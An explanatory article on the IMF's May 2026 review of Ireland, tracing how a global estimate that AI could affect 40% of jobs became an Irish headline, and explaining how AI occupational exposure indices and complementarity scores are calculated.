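# The IMF's May 2026 warning that AI could affect more than 40% of Irish jobs

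## What the IMF said about Ireland in May 2026

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors its member countries' economies and lends to those in financial trouble. In May 2026 a team of IMF economists spent two weeks in Dublin for the yearly review of Ireland. On the day they finished, Irish media reported an IMF warning that artificial intelligence (AI) could affect more than 40% of jobs in the country, either by helping workers or by replacing them.

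The 40% figure was a global estimate that the IMF had first published in January 2024. Yan Sun, who led the team, told journalists that the figure was global and could be higher for some advanced countries. About Ireland, the IMF staff wrote only that the country is more exposed to AI than many other advanced economies. Exposure is how much the abilities or tasks a job requires overlap with what AI can do. A highly exposed worker may become more productive and better paid, or may lose their job, and a measure of exposure does not distinguish between these outcomes.

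### The review and its documents

The Dublin visit was part of an Article IV consultation, named after the article of the IMF's founding agreement that provides for it. The IMF holds one with each member country, usually every year. Staff visit, collect economic data, discuss policy with officials and then write a report for the Executive Board, which represents all the member countries, according to the Government of Ireland's *Ministers Donohoe and Chambers welcome IMF assessment of Irish economy*, from the previous year's round. Ireland had borrowed heavily from the IMF between 2010 and 2013, but it had no IMF loans outstanding in May 2026, and the government did not have to follow the staff's advice.

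The talks ran from 12 to 25 May, according to the IMF's *Ireland 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026), which contains the staff report. Sun's team consisted of Rossen Rozenov and Yang Yang, from the IMF's European Department, and Mohammad Khabbazan, from elsewhere in the IMF. They met Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister and finance minister; Jack Chambers, the minister for public expenditure; and Gabriel Makhlouf, the governor of the central bank. They also met trade unionists, members of parliament and people from private companies.

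On 25 May the staff issued a concluding statement and Sun briefed reporters in Dublin. The IMF's *Italy* (2026), a concluding statement from two days later, describes the contents of such statements as preliminary staff findings, which the Executive Board does not necessarily share. Sun's team completed the full staff report on 10 June, and the IMF published it on 29 June, after the Board had endorsed the staff's conclusions without a meeting. The Board does this when the directors agree that a case needs no formal discussion. The IMF published a Selected Issues paper alongside the report, which is background research that supports a review. Khabbazan wrote this paper alone.

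A remark at the briefing, the concluding statement and the staff report are not equally authoritative, although all three reach the public as "the IMF says". The 40% figure is the least authoritative because it was given in answer to reporters.

### An economy of multinationals

Foreign-owned companies (multinationals) account for so much of Ireland's output that the size of its economy is hard to measure. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure, was €639 billion in 2025. Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) has devised a second measure, modified gross national income, that leaves out the multinationals' global operations. IMF staff estimate that it was €337 billion, just over half of GDP.

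The two measures also move differently. GDP grew by 12.3% in 2025 and modified income by about 4%. In the first quarter of 2026, GDP was about 17% lower than a year earlier. Drug companies had rushed shipments to the United States in early 2025, apparently partly to get ahead of new tariffs, and exports had since returned to more normal levels.

Pharmaceuticals make up around half of Ireland's goods exports but employ about 2.5% of its workers. This matters when discussing AI and Irish jobs because an industry can move GDP by several points while employing few people. Computer services, which a few large technology companies dominate, make up more than 60% of services exports. In the financial sector, investment funds and other non-bank finance companies in Ireland held more than €7 trillion of assets in 2025, over 20 times the country's modified national income.

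The state relies on the same companies for revenue. The IMF staff cite a finding by the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the country's budget watchdog, that three firms pay almost half of all corporation tax. The staff also estimate that activity inside Ireland cannot explain about half of the 2025 corporation tax receipts, some €18 billion. If a handful of foreign companies cut back, because of AI or for any other reason, the Irish budget would suffer along with their employees.

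### What the IMF put in writing

The main passage on AI and work is paragraph 29 of the staff report. The staff call Ireland "relatively more exposed to AI than many advanced economies" because of its concentration of information and communication technology (ICT), financial services and other knowledge-intensive industries. Citing the Irish Department of Finance, they add that employment growth in these sectors appears to be weakening, particularly among younger people. The rest of the paragraph is advice on skills, innovation and labour mobility.

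Paragraph 29 contains no percentage of jobs, and neither does any other part of the staff report.

The concluding statement had much the same passage. *Irish economic resilience cannot be taken for granted*, from the public broadcaster RTÉ, quoted the sentence on exposure in full, along with the reason for it and a sentence on retraining. The Irish Examiner's *IMF calls for enhanced property tax and fewer Vat reductions* quoted more of the passage. Neither outlet quoted any figure from it, which suggests that the 40% figure came up at the press briefing.

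The staff report mentions AI in about a dozen other places, most of which have little to do with job losses. The staff worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks and the power that data centres need. They also see a risk that AI will widen the productivity gap between multinationals and Irish-owned firms. In a paragraph on household debt, they describe well-paid borrowers, especially those who work for multinationals, as vulnerable to "AI disruptions". This is about as close as they come to naming a group of workers at risk.

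Judging by the table of risks at the back of the report, IMF staff thought an AI bust was a likelier threat to Irish jobs than large-scale replacement of workers by AI. The table lists the staff's subjective likelihood for each risk, where "high" means a 30 to 50% chance and "medium" means 10 to 30%. They rate as high the chance of a "disorderly AI correction", in which investors lose faith in AI's promised productivity gains and markets fall sharply. In Ireland, multinationals would then retrench, lowering employment growth and tax receipts. The staff rate as medium the chance of an "AI acceleration", in which firms adopt the technology fast and productivity jumps. The table describes this mainly as good news, with a reminder that workers will need retraining. It has no separate entry for AI replacing workers on a large scale.

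Their forecast fits this reading. They projected that Irish employment would grow by 1.2% in 2026 and by slightly less in each later year, down to 0.8% in 2031, with unemployment steady at about 5%. Economists who expected AI to eliminate a large share of Irish jobs within five years would not have projected this growth. The forecast does not rule out a severe shock, however, because a baseline leaves out disasters that forecasters consider possible but unlikely.

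The section on AI in *Ireland Selected Issues* (Khabbazan 2026) does not give the share of jobs exposed to AI either. It uses a model of the economy to estimate how AI-driven productivity gains could affect Irish output and trade. The model assumes no displacement (the loss of an existing job because AI does its work) and no unemployment.

### What Yan Sun said

*AI Could Impact More Than 40% Of All Jobs In Ireland* (Monks, 2026), published on Radio Nova's website, gives the fullest record of the exchange at the briefing. It quotes Sun as saying of the figure, "This is at a global level." She added that the number could be higher for some advanced countries, and said, "Definitely, Ireland's exposure to AI transformation is higher than most advanced countries." According to Monks, she also thought Ireland was in a good position to benefit.

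Monks printed the words "than 40 per cent" in brackets as an editor's addition, so Sun's own quoted words contain no number. In speech, Sun compared Ireland with "most" advanced economies, a slightly stronger claim than her team's comparison with "many" in the staff report.

She had good reason to say that the figure could be higher. The IMF research behind the 40% global figure also gave a figure of about 60% for advanced economies. Reporters could also have used a figure for Ireland itself. Slides from Ireland's Department of Finance (2026), dated the same month as the briefing, give 63%, taken from an earlier department study that drew on the IMF's method.

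### How a world figure became an Irish one

The Irish Examiner reported the 40% figure correctly. In the last line of its story, it attributed the figure to earlier IMF research on jobs globally, separate from what the mission had just said about Ireland. It made one small error, paraphrasing "many advanced economies" as other advanced economies. RTÉ left the figure out.

Others conflated the two. Newstalk's *IMF warns that AI could impact over 40% of Irish jobs* (2026), which went online at 16.28 on the day of the briefing to introduce a radio discussion, attributed the warning to the "Irish Monetary Fund". Monks's headline made the same claim about Irish jobs. Her story first reports Sun as saying that AI would complement or replace 40% of Irish jobs, but within a few lines it quotes Sun saying that the figure is global.

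In *IMF report on AI's effect on jobs reaffirms Government needs a plan*, a statement from the Social Democrats, an opposition party, the parliamentarian Deputy Gibney said the IMF had reported that AI could affect over 40% of jobs in Ireland because its economy was "relatively more exposed". The IMF did not make that causal link. It used those three words to compare Ireland with other countries, without attaching a percentage. Gibney also described the exposure as being to "the risks the technology poses to employment", whereas the IMF staff wrote of exposure to AI, which also covers the workers it helps.

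Readers took the headline's figure for the result of an IMF study of Ireland, but no such result existed. It is reasonable to conclude that the Irish share is above 40% if AI affects 40% of jobs worldwide and Ireland is more exposed than most rich countries. However, the headline made Ireland's exposure sound lower than the IMF's own research would suggest. The IMF's figure for advanced economies is 60%, and a country that stands out among them ought to be near or above that, so a more careful headline would have given a higher number.

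The timing helped the story spread. The previous week, Meta, the owner of Facebook, had told the government that it planned to cut 20% of its Irish staff, roughly 350 people, and the software company Oracle was planning to cut about 150. Monks and the Social Democrats both mentioned these cuts alongside the IMF's figure, which would naturally lead readers to associate the 40% with redundancies.

Monks's story also quotes Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, on a coming technological revolution, the need for safety nets and retraining, and the danger to well-paid jobs. It doesn't date these remarks, so in a report on the Dublin briefing they read as comments on Ireland. They almost certainly come from a blog post Georgieva wrote in January 2024, when the IMF released the study behind the 40% figure. Silicon Republic's *More than 40pc of jobs will be affected by AI, says IMF*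 described that post on 15 January 2024. TechCentral.ie's *IMF says 40% of jobs will be impacted by AI*, another account of the study, quoted Georgieva as writing that AI increases inequality among workers in most scenarios and that policymakers must act to prevent greater social tensions. Monks's paraphrase follows that passage point by point.

The passage on winners and losers has the same origin. Williams reported the original study for the PA news agency in *Artificial intelligence will affect 40% of jobs globally, IMF warns*. He wrote that about half of the affected workers in advanced economies would benefit, while the rest "could see" lower salaries and reduced hiring, and then gave a quotation that begins "in the most extreme cases". Monks uses the same quotation but writes that the other half "will see" lower salaries. Her story about Ireland therefore states as a prediction what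 Williams reported as a possibility for workers in advanced economies in general.

The mission had come to Dublin to discuss subjects other than AI, and Sun spent most of the briefing, judging by the Irish Examiner's account, on property tax, VAT, spending and energy. Coverage of the staff report in June had the same priorities. The Irish Times' *IMF warns Government not to stoke Ireland's full-capacity economy with unnecessary spending* (2026) put the budget in its headline. The government's response, reported in The Anglo-Celt's *Government welcomes IMF's annual report on the economy* (2026), focused on how well the economy had withstood shocks from abroad.

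### The same figures in the autumn

The IMF returned to the subject in a background note, *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* (2026), prepared for an informal meeting of European Union finance ministers on 18 and 19 September, again in Dublin. According to the note, about 60% of workers in advanced European economies are in highly exposed occupations, compared with 45% in emerging Europe and 40% worldwide. Ireland is one of the 27 countries in the advanced group, but the group's average is weighted by working-age population, so Irish workers barely affect it.

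The note also classes about half of the exposed jobs as work in which AI can assist people and raise their productivity. It describes the net effect on jobs, counting those AI will create, replace or leave alone, as uncertain. Consistent with this, Reuters' *IMF tells EU ministers AI could boost growth but increase economic strains* (2026) gave the 60% as the share of workers in highly exposed occupations and said that some of them could become more productive while others faced displacement.

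Georgieva used stronger language at the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok on 12 October. *'A slow-moving tsunami'* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that she used that phrase for AI's effect on jobs and taxes, and warned that the technology could tilt the economy towards the owners of capital and away from workers. Three days later, in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) repeated the familiar figures of roughly 40% of jobs worldwide and about 60% in advanced economies. For the 40% she linked to the January 2024 study, which the September note also cites for its estimates. She wrote that it was too early to predict the toll on jobs and that there was "no apparent impact on the job market" so far, though she expected the nature of work to change faster in future.

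## How exposure to AI is measured

The IMF's figures for the world and for advanced economies, and the Irish government's figure for Ireland, are all based on the AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE) index. Three American academics, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), published it in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, about a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. They wanted to give other researchers a dataset for studying how AI affects occupations, companies and regions. The index scores each occupation's exposure to AI using the abilities that the work requires.

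Felten and colleagues wrote that they were "agnostic" about whether AI would assist people or replace them, and warned against taking a high score to mean that a machine could do the job.

### Ten uses of AI and 52 abilities

The index starts from ten uses of AI: abstract strategy games such as chess and Go, real-time video games, image recognition, answering questions about images, image generation, reading comprehension, language modelling, translation, speech recognition, and recognising instruments in recorded music. Felten and colleagues took them from a list kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, choosing the uses in which the foundation had recorded progress since 2010.

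The data on human abilities come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of American occupations. O*NET lists 52 abilities, including oral comprehension, deductive reasoning, finger dexterity and static strength. For each occupation, it rates how important each ability is on a scale up to 5, and the level required on a scale up to 7.

To connect the two lists, the researchers surveyed people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small jobs for pay. They used the answers to score how closely each AI use relates to each ability, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (closely related). The scores reflect respondents' opinions, and the researchers did not test any AI systems at this stage. As a check, Felten and colleagues looked separately at respondents with graduate degrees and at those with degrees in computer science or engineering, and found much the same pattern.

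Adding up an ability's ten scores gives its exposure, a number between 0 and 10. An occupation's exposure is then the average across its abilities, with more weight on the abilities that matter most in that job:

AIOEₖ = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ) ÷ Σⱼ (Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ)

Here k is the occupation and j indexes the 52 abilities. A is the ability's exposure to AI, L is the level of the ability that the occupation requires, and I is the ability's importance to the occupation. Felten and colleagues divide L and I by the maximum of their scales so that the two have equal weight.

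Take an invented occupation, a parcel-office clerk, that needs only three abilities. All the numbers are made up.

| Ability | Exposure (A) | Importance (I) | Level (L) | Weight (L × I) | A × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written comprehension | 7 | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 | 3.5 ÷ 7 = 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Speech recognition | 6 | 5 ÷ 5 = 1.0 | 2.1 ÷ 7 = 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Finger dexterity | 4 | 2.5 ÷ 5 = 0.5 | 2.8 ÷ 7 = 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
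| Total | | | | 0.9 | 5.4 |

The clerk's score is 5.4 ÷ 0.9, or 6.0. Suppose the office gives the clerk a lot of sorting and packing to do, so that finger dexterity rises to an importance of 5 and a level of 5.6. Its weight rises to 0.8, which changes the totals and lowers the score to 7.8 ÷ 1.5, or 5.2. The clerk reads and listens as much as before, but reading and listening now make up a smaller part of the job.

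Dividing by the total weight also makes a large difference for real occupations. Without that step, surgeons had the third-highest exposure and physicists the fourth-highest. Surgeons ranked that high because they use so many abilities, many of them physical. After the division, physicists ranked 61st and surgeons 387th, near the middle of the list.

As a last step, Felten and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the average occupation gets zero. A negative score therefore means less exposure than average. Each score gives an occupation's exposure relative to the others and has no unit, such as hours of work or number of tasks.

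### Which jobs come out high

Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries rank highest for exposure to AI. Dancers, fitness trainers, painters' helpers, roofers and bricklayers rank lowest. Surgeons and slaughterhouse workers both cut flesh and need steady hands, but surgeons are at the 52nd percentile and slaughterhouse workers at the 2nd, because surgery also takes a great deal of reasoning.

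An occupation's exposure score also depends on abilities other than reasoning. Cognitive abilities make up about 80% of the abilities used by both accountants and mathematical technicians, yet accountants rank at the 99th percentile for exposure and the technicians at the 68th. The difference comes from the remaining 20%. For accountants, this is almost entirely sight, hearing and speech perception, while for technicians it is split about evenly between those and bodily abilities. Accountants score higher because the survey respondents saw a stronger connection between AI and perception than between AI and bodily abilities.

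When Felten and colleagues averaged the scores by industry, investment firms ranked first, with accounting, insurance and legal services close behind. Software publishers were ninth and computer systems design thirteenth. Ireland's high exposure could be predicted from this list because its economy relies heavily on these industries.

The researchers also compared the scores with job advertisements and found that employers asked for AI skills more often in the more exposed occupations. This is some evidence that the index identifies the jobs where people use AI, but it can't show whether those jobs are growing or shrinking.

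### From scores to percentages

To calculate the share of a country's workers who are exposed, researchers must decide how high a score counts as exposed. Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues set the cutoff at the median in *Gen-AI*, the January 2024 study behind the 40% figure. Occupations in the upper half of the ranking count as "high exposure" and the rest as "low exposure".

They then used employment data from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, to see how many people in each country do the jobs above the line. Their dataset covers 142 countries, and the published averages use 125 of them, weighted by working-age population. This produced the 40% for the world and the 60% for advanced economies. The share was 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries.

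60% of workers can be above the median for exposure because the median is taken across occupations, and each occupation counts once, however many people work in it. If a country has more office staff than builders and farm workers, more than half of its workforce will be in the upper half of the list of occupations. The share is almost 70% in the United Kingdom, which has many managers, professionals and clerks, and 26% in India, where most people farm, practise a craft or do unskilled labour.

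The gap in exposure between 40% worldwide and 60% in rich countries reflects what people do for a living, not how much AI they had bought or how good it was.

Across the advanced economies, the share of workers in low-exposure jobs ranges from 22.5% to 53.6%, so the high-exposure share ranges from 46.4% to 77.5%.

Cazzaniga and colleagues state their assumptions. They assume that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere, so a bank clerk in Lagos gets the same score as one in Limerick, based on an American description of the job. They also assume that AI will affect everyone within an occupation alike. They hold the mix of occupations fixed, which they say makes the results more relevant to the short and medium term than to the long term. According to the cover page, the note expresses its authors' views and not necessarily those of the IMF.

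### Ireland's 63%

The Irish government produced its own version of the IMF's analysis. Ní Aodha's *'Transformative' effect of AI on Irish workforce examined by Government* reported that civil servants were working on it with the IMF team behind the January research. The finance and enterprise departments published it in June 2024 in a series called *Artificial Intelligence: Friend or Foe?* According to the Department of Finance's *Ministers McGrath and Burke publish 'Artificial Intelligence: Friend or Foe' reports* (2024), 63% of Irish employment is in highly exposed occupations. The department called this "marginally more exposed" than the advanced-economy average of 60%.

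The figures probably describe the workforce in 2021. That year comes from *Irish Labour Market Faces High AI Exposure*, a summary of the study on the job site WhatJobs. The department's announcement doesn't give a date for the data.

WhatJobs reports that 97% of people in finance and insurance work in highly exposed occupations, as do 94% of those in information and communication. *How AI is transforming the Irish Labour Market* (Smyth, 2025), written for the expert group that advises the government on skills, confirms the 94% figure. Agriculture, forestry and fishing is the least exposed sector.

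Irish women are much more exposed to AI than men. *The Future of Work* (Wilson, 2024), a presentation by an economist at the Nevin Economic Research Institute, a trade union research body, puts the shares at 76% for women and 51% for men. These figures fit the national 63% if women hold about 48% of the jobs. The department says more women work in administration and customer service, while men are more likely to work in farming or construction. The index does not take sex into account, so the whole difference comes from the jobs that women and men do.

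Dublin has the highest exposed share of any region, at 71%. If Dublin has around 30% of the country's jobs, the average for the rest of Ireland is about 60%, the same as for advanced economies as a group. Younger workers are slightly more exposed than older ones, and exposure rises with pay and education.

Five of the civil servants later published the work in an academic journal as *Occupational exposures, complementarity and the potential consequences of A.I. for the labour market* (Williamson, Coates and colleagues, 2025). They again concluded that Ireland is more exposed than other advanced economies, and that women and younger workers are more exposed than men and older workers.

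The 63% is the best available figure for Ireland on this definition, but it is not an independent check on the IMF's estimate, because the civil servants applied the same index and the same kind of cut-off to Irish employment data. If Felten and colleagues misjudged how exposed accountants are, the Irish estimate repeats that error.

The comparison is also weaker evidence than it looks that Ireland is unusual among rich countries. Ireland's share is only three percentage points above the 60% average, and the IMF's figure for the UK is higher than Ireland's. The average is weighted by population, so the United States, which is itself at about 60%, pulls it strongly towards its own level. A country can therefore be above the average and still be below many of its neighbours. The IMF also calculated the average from broad groups of occupations, whereas the Irish study appears to use finer ones,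 since a later chart based on it lists telephone salespeople separately from telephonists. That difference alone could move a country's share by a few points.

*The emerging impact of AI on employment patterns in Ireland* (Hrynczuk, 2026), a finance department presentation from the day after the IMF's Dublin briefing, calls Ireland's labour market one of the most exposed globally. That is true, because most countries are poorer and have proportionally fewer office workers. Yan Sun's claim that Ireland is more exposed than most advanced economies is harder to support from these numbers. The 63% alone doesn't establish it, though she may have had other evidence, such as the size of Ireland's technology and finance sectors.

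### The reasoning behind "more than 40%"

None of this was in the headline, which arrived at an Irish figure by a different route. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. *About 40% of the world's workers are in high-exposure occupations.* Cazzaniga and colleagues found this, with "high" meaning above the median.
2. *The Irish share is higher than the world's.* Sun and her team compared Ireland only with other advanced economies, so the argument needs the further fact that advanced economies are above 40% themselves. They are. Even the least exposed one in the IMF's averages was at 46.4%. Those averages cover 32 of the 35 advanced economies in the dataset, and Ireland is in the dataset.
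3. *Therefore more than 40% of Irish workers are in high-exposure occupations.* This follows.
4. *AI could affect the job of anyone in a high-exposure occupation.* This is what turns a ranking into a warning. It is true, but AI could also affect jobs below the median, so the line between "could be affected" and "could not" is one that the headline added.

The conclusion that AI could affect more than 40% of Irish jobs holds, but 40% is well below the 63% figure. Smyth reports that Ireland had 173,400 ICT specialists in 2024 and that they made up 6.3% of employment, which implies a workforce of about 2.75 million. On that basis, 40% would be 1.1 million workers and 63% more than 1.7 million, a difference of some 600,000.

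### What a ranking cannot register

A more serious problem is that the percentage depends on how occupations compare with the median occupation, so it can stay the same even if AI is much less capable. If AI were only a tenth as capable as the survey respondents thought, and every score for how an AI use relates to an ability fell to a tenth of its value, the parcel clerk's score would drop from 6.0 to 0.6. Every other occupation's score would fall in the same proportion. The ranking and the median occupation would not change, so Ireland's figure would still be 63%.

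If AI improved evenly across all tasks, the median exposure score would rise with the others and no occupation would cross it. Uneven progress could push some occupations above the median, but only by pushing others below it, because half of them are always in the lower half, however much AI advances. The national share would then shift slightly, in either direction, depending on how many people work in the occupations that switched sides. Otherwise, the share can change only when workers move between occupations or statisticians revise job descriptions.

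If the IMF had rerun the calculation with the same index before Georgieva repeated the 40% and 60% figures in October 2026, it would have got almost the same result as in January 2024.

AI models improved in the meantime. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported lengths of up to 27 hours for public models, on a new and harder set of tasks. In March 2025 the length was about an hour. The AIOE gives an Irish programmer the same score on both dates, even though AI went from helping with a function to being able to take on several days' work.

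### Old applications, and abilities that aren't tasks

The index's choice of ten AI uses also makes it dated. Felten and colleagues gave each use equal weight, so recognising the instruments in a piece of music counts as much as language modelling, the technology behind current chatbots. Updates to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's list had already slowed after 2017. The Irish finance department warned in 2024 that all ten uses were "narrow" AI and that the measure missed robots and newer uses, such as summarising documents. RTÉ's *Almost a third of jobs could be negatively impacted by AI* said that the data did not capture tools like ChatGPT, a caveat most coverage had dropped by 2026.

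The ranking of jobs probably still holds, even though the technology behind it is out of date. When Felten and colleagues left out some of the ten uses of AI and recalculated, the scores hardly changed, because people associate almost every kind of AI with thinking and perceiving. Today's chatbots would presumably fit the same pattern, so an updated list would still put accountants near the top and roofers near the bottom.

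But if the choice of AI uses makes so little difference, the index mostly measures how far a job depends on the mind and the senses rather than the body. That is useful to know, but it tells us less about AI than the index's name suggests. The index would also fail if AI-controlled robots became common on building sites, because the jobs it ranks as least exposed would then be affected. Cazzaniga and colleagues list the combination of AI and robotics among the things their framework leaves out.

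Another difficulty is that the AIOE scores abilities, such as deductive reasoning, while employers pay people to do tasks. Preparing a tax return, for example, takes deductive reasoning, some knowledge of tax law, the client's paperwork and a signature from someone who will answer for mistakes. An AI system might excel at the reasoning and still be unable to complete the return, or it might complete the return in a way that has little to do with how an accountant reasons.

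Studies that use the AIOE often treat it as a measure of the tasks AI can perform. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs*, which looks for early signs of upheaval in employment, explain exposure as the number of an occupation's tasks that AI can perform, then rank occupations by the AIOE. *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, which extends the measure of Felten and colleagues to 23 countries, goes further and treats it as a proxy for how far AI can automate an occupation's tasks, although Felten and colleagues had explicitly said that it did not measure this. *AI exposure and task detachability*, on migrant workers in the United States, is more careful, and describes the AIOE as a measure of potential exposure that cannot establish whether an employer has adopted AI.

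Most official users of the index are careful too. Statistics Canada labels its estimates from an adjusted version "experimental". Hrynczuk's slides describe the measure as relative and their conclusions as early signals. Cazzaniga and colleagues also acknowledge that the scores are relative, but argue that the categories still show the broad differences between occupations. That is a fair defence of using the index to compare bank clerks with bricklayers, or Ireland with India, but not of the sentence "AI could affect 40% of jobs", which most people will read as an absolute amount.

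### Other ways of counting

Researchers have used many other measures, and the results depend on what they count. The most famous estimate, by Frey and Osborne in 2013, was that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. As Wilson notes, they judged whether technology could automate whole occupations, which is much more drastic than exposure. Although the two figures look alike in a headline, the share of jobs at risk of automation is a different measure from the share exposed to AI.

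Autor and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, used three indices: an earlier measure by Felten and colleagues, a score for how suitable work is for machine learning, and an index by the economist Michael Webb. They used all three because each rests on different assumptions about what AI can do. *Follow the money* instead bases its measure on what AI startups are working on, which has the advantage of reflecting products that somebody is trying to sell.

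The ILO's index comes closest to fixing the AIOE's faults. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) scores individual tasks by how far generative AI, which produces text and images, could automate them. The scale is fixed, so the exposed share can rise when the ILO scores the tasks again for better models. About a quarter of the world's workers, and about a third in high-income countries, are in occupations that the index rates as having some exposure. Those shares are far below the IMF's 40% and 60%, although the ILO's index is newer and accounts for modern chatbots. The IMF's cut-off automatically counts half of all occupations as exposed and the ILO's doesn't, so the lower figures don't mean that AI threatens fewer people than the IMF thought.

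Estimates of global exposure in Hrynczuk's slides range from 18 to 40%. The figure in the Irish headlines was at the top of this range, which the Irish finance department showed to economists the next day.

Doorley, O'Connor and colleagues studied AI and income inequality in Ireland in a joint project between the Department of Finance and the Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI), an Irish research body. Department slides show that the project relied on the IMF's adjusted version of the AIOE and used a 2021 index by Tolan and colleagues as a check. Much of what Irish officials know about exposure therefore comes from the same set of scores.

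Smyth cites one outside figure, a LinkedIn estimate that generative AI could disrupt the work of 75% of people in the technology sector. That is lower than the Irish study's 94%, but both methods put technology near the top. The results differ for hotels and restaurants. LinkedIn lists accommodation and food among the other highly affected sectors, while Felten and colleagues rank dining-room attendants as the seventh least exposed of all occupations.

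There is some evidence that Irish jobs more exposed to AI have changed more. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* sorted Irish occupations into four groups by AI exposure and measured how the skills they required changed between 2019 and 2025. The most exposed quarter had an average net change of 4.45 skills per occupation, compared with 1.15 in the least exposed quarter. However, office jobs were already changing before chatbots, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to AI.

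A more direct approach is to ask who uses AI. Smyth cites CSO figures showing that just over 15% of Irish enterprises used AI in 2024, up from 8% in 2023. An OECD survey of small and medium-sized firms in seven countries found that 33% of the Irish firms used generative AI, a lower share than in Germany and Austria but higher than in the UK. The OECD figure is about twice the CSO's, presumably because the two surveys asked different firms different questions. Neither figure can be converted into a share of workers, because large companies use AI far more than small ones and employ more people each. A firm also counts as a user whether one employee has tried a chatbot or the whole accounts department depends on it.

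## Which exposed jobs AI may help and which it may replace

The AIOE gives lawyers and telemarketers similar scores because both jobs depend on language, which AI handles well. But a good AI tool may help a lawyer get through more cases, while it may take over a telemarketer's calls entirely. *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023) added a second score to separate such jobs. It measures complementarity, or how likely AI is to assist workers rather than replace them, given the job's setting and skill needs. The Irish government used the same score to estimate that 30% of the country's jobs are at risk of replacement.

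### Scoring a job's working conditions

The data come from O*NET, the American database behind the AIOE, but from a different part of it. O*NET rates each occupation from 0 to 100 on 57 "work contexts", which describe the physical and social conditions of the work. Pizzinelli and colleagues picked the 11 they thought mattered most to whether AI would work unsupervised. They added O*NET's "job zone", a grade from 1 to 5 for the education, training and experience a job requires, and multiplied it by 20 to put it on a similar scale. They sorted these 12 items into six components.

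The table applies the method to two jobs, with invented scores.

| Component | What it covers | Lawyer | Telemarketer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face contact, public speaking | 80 | 45 |
| Responsibility | For outcomes, for other people's health | 50 | 30 |
| Physical conditions | Working outdoors, closeness to other people | 40 | 25 |
| Criticality | Cost of errors, freedom to decide, frequency of decisions | 75 | 55 |
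| Routine | How unstructured the work is, and how little of it machines already do | 75 | 45 |
| Skills | Job zone × 20 | 100 | 40 |
| Average | | 70 | 40 |

Each component depends on a guess about what employers and the public will accept. A jury will probably still want a human advocate, patients will want someone to be accountable for mistakes, and AI needs expensive robots to work outdoors. Machines have long taken over routine work. Long training counts in a job's favour because professions that already spend years teaching recruits can add AI to the syllabus.

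Dividing the average by 100 gives the complementarity score, θ (theta), which is 0.70 for the lawyer and 0.40 for the telemarketer. Among real occupations it runs from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, with a median of 0.58. Pizzinelli and colleagues use it to discount an occupation's exposure:

C-AIOEᵢ = AIOEᵢ × (1 − (θᵢ − θₘᵢₙ))

Here i is the occupation and θₘᵢₙ is the lowest complementarity of any occupation, 0.31. The AIOE scores have not yet been rescaled to an average of zero, so they are all positive. If the lawyer and the telemarketer both have an exposure of 6.5, the lawyer's adjusted score is 6.5 × (1 − 0.39), or 4.0, and the telemarketer's is 6.5 × (1 − 0.09), or 5.9. A higher C-AIOE is meant to indicate a greater risk of replacement.

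The formula gives odd results for manual work. *Artificial Intelligence and income inequality in Ireland* (Doorley, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) reports that sewing machine operators have the lowest complementarity of any occupation in the Irish data, so they get no discount. If their exposure is 5.2, their C-AIOE is also 5.2, well above the lawyer's 4.0. Taken literally, AI threatens the machinist more than the lawyer, although it overlaps much less with the machinist's work. Something similar happens with real scores. When Doorley and colleagues averaged the C-AIOE within broad groups of Irish occupations, general and keyboard clerks scored highest, as one would expect, but health professionals scored lowest, below every group of manual workers.

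### Four groups of jobs

Sorting jobs into groups avoids this problem because it keeps exposure and complementarity apart. Pizzinelli and colleagues split the occupations at the median of each score:

- *High exposure, high complementarity.* Lawyers and judges are examples. AI may make these workers more productive, which could raise demand for them and their pay.
- *High exposure, low complementarity.* Clerks and telemarketers are in this group. AI may do much of the work unaided, so demand and pay could fall. Irish officials call these jobs "at risk".
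- *Low exposure, high complementarity.* Pizzinelli and colleagues put surgeons here.
- *Low exposure, low complementarity.* Dishwashers and dancers are examples.

Cazzaniga and colleagues merged the two low-exposure groups in their January 2024 study because whether AI would assist or replace workers matters little if AI has hardly anything to do with their jobs.

Irish civil servants divided the 63% figure in the same way. According to the Department of Finance, 33% of Irish employment is in exposed occupations that AI is likely to complement, and 30% is in those where it could replace workers. Silicon Republic's *Jury still out on benefits versus costs of AI* (2024) reported that the at-risk group includes 72 occupations and more than 800,000 workers. Managers, directors and senior officials are among those likely to benefit.

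Both percentages are shares of all Irish jobs, so they add up to the 63% that are exposed. Wilson (2024) and the Irish Examiner's *Irish labour market more exposed to AI than most advanced economies* described them as shares of the exposed jobs. If that were correct, only 19% of Irish jobs (30% of 63%) would be at risk, and more than a third of the exposed jobs would belong to neither group. The Examiner also reported that AI "will substitute 30% of jobs", but the study found a risk that it could.

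### Is Ireland in more danger than other rich countries?

Cazzaniga and colleagues give the same split for three groups of countries.

| | Exposed, high complementarity | Exposed, low complementarity | All exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 33% | 30% | 63% |
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| Emerging markets | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 26% |

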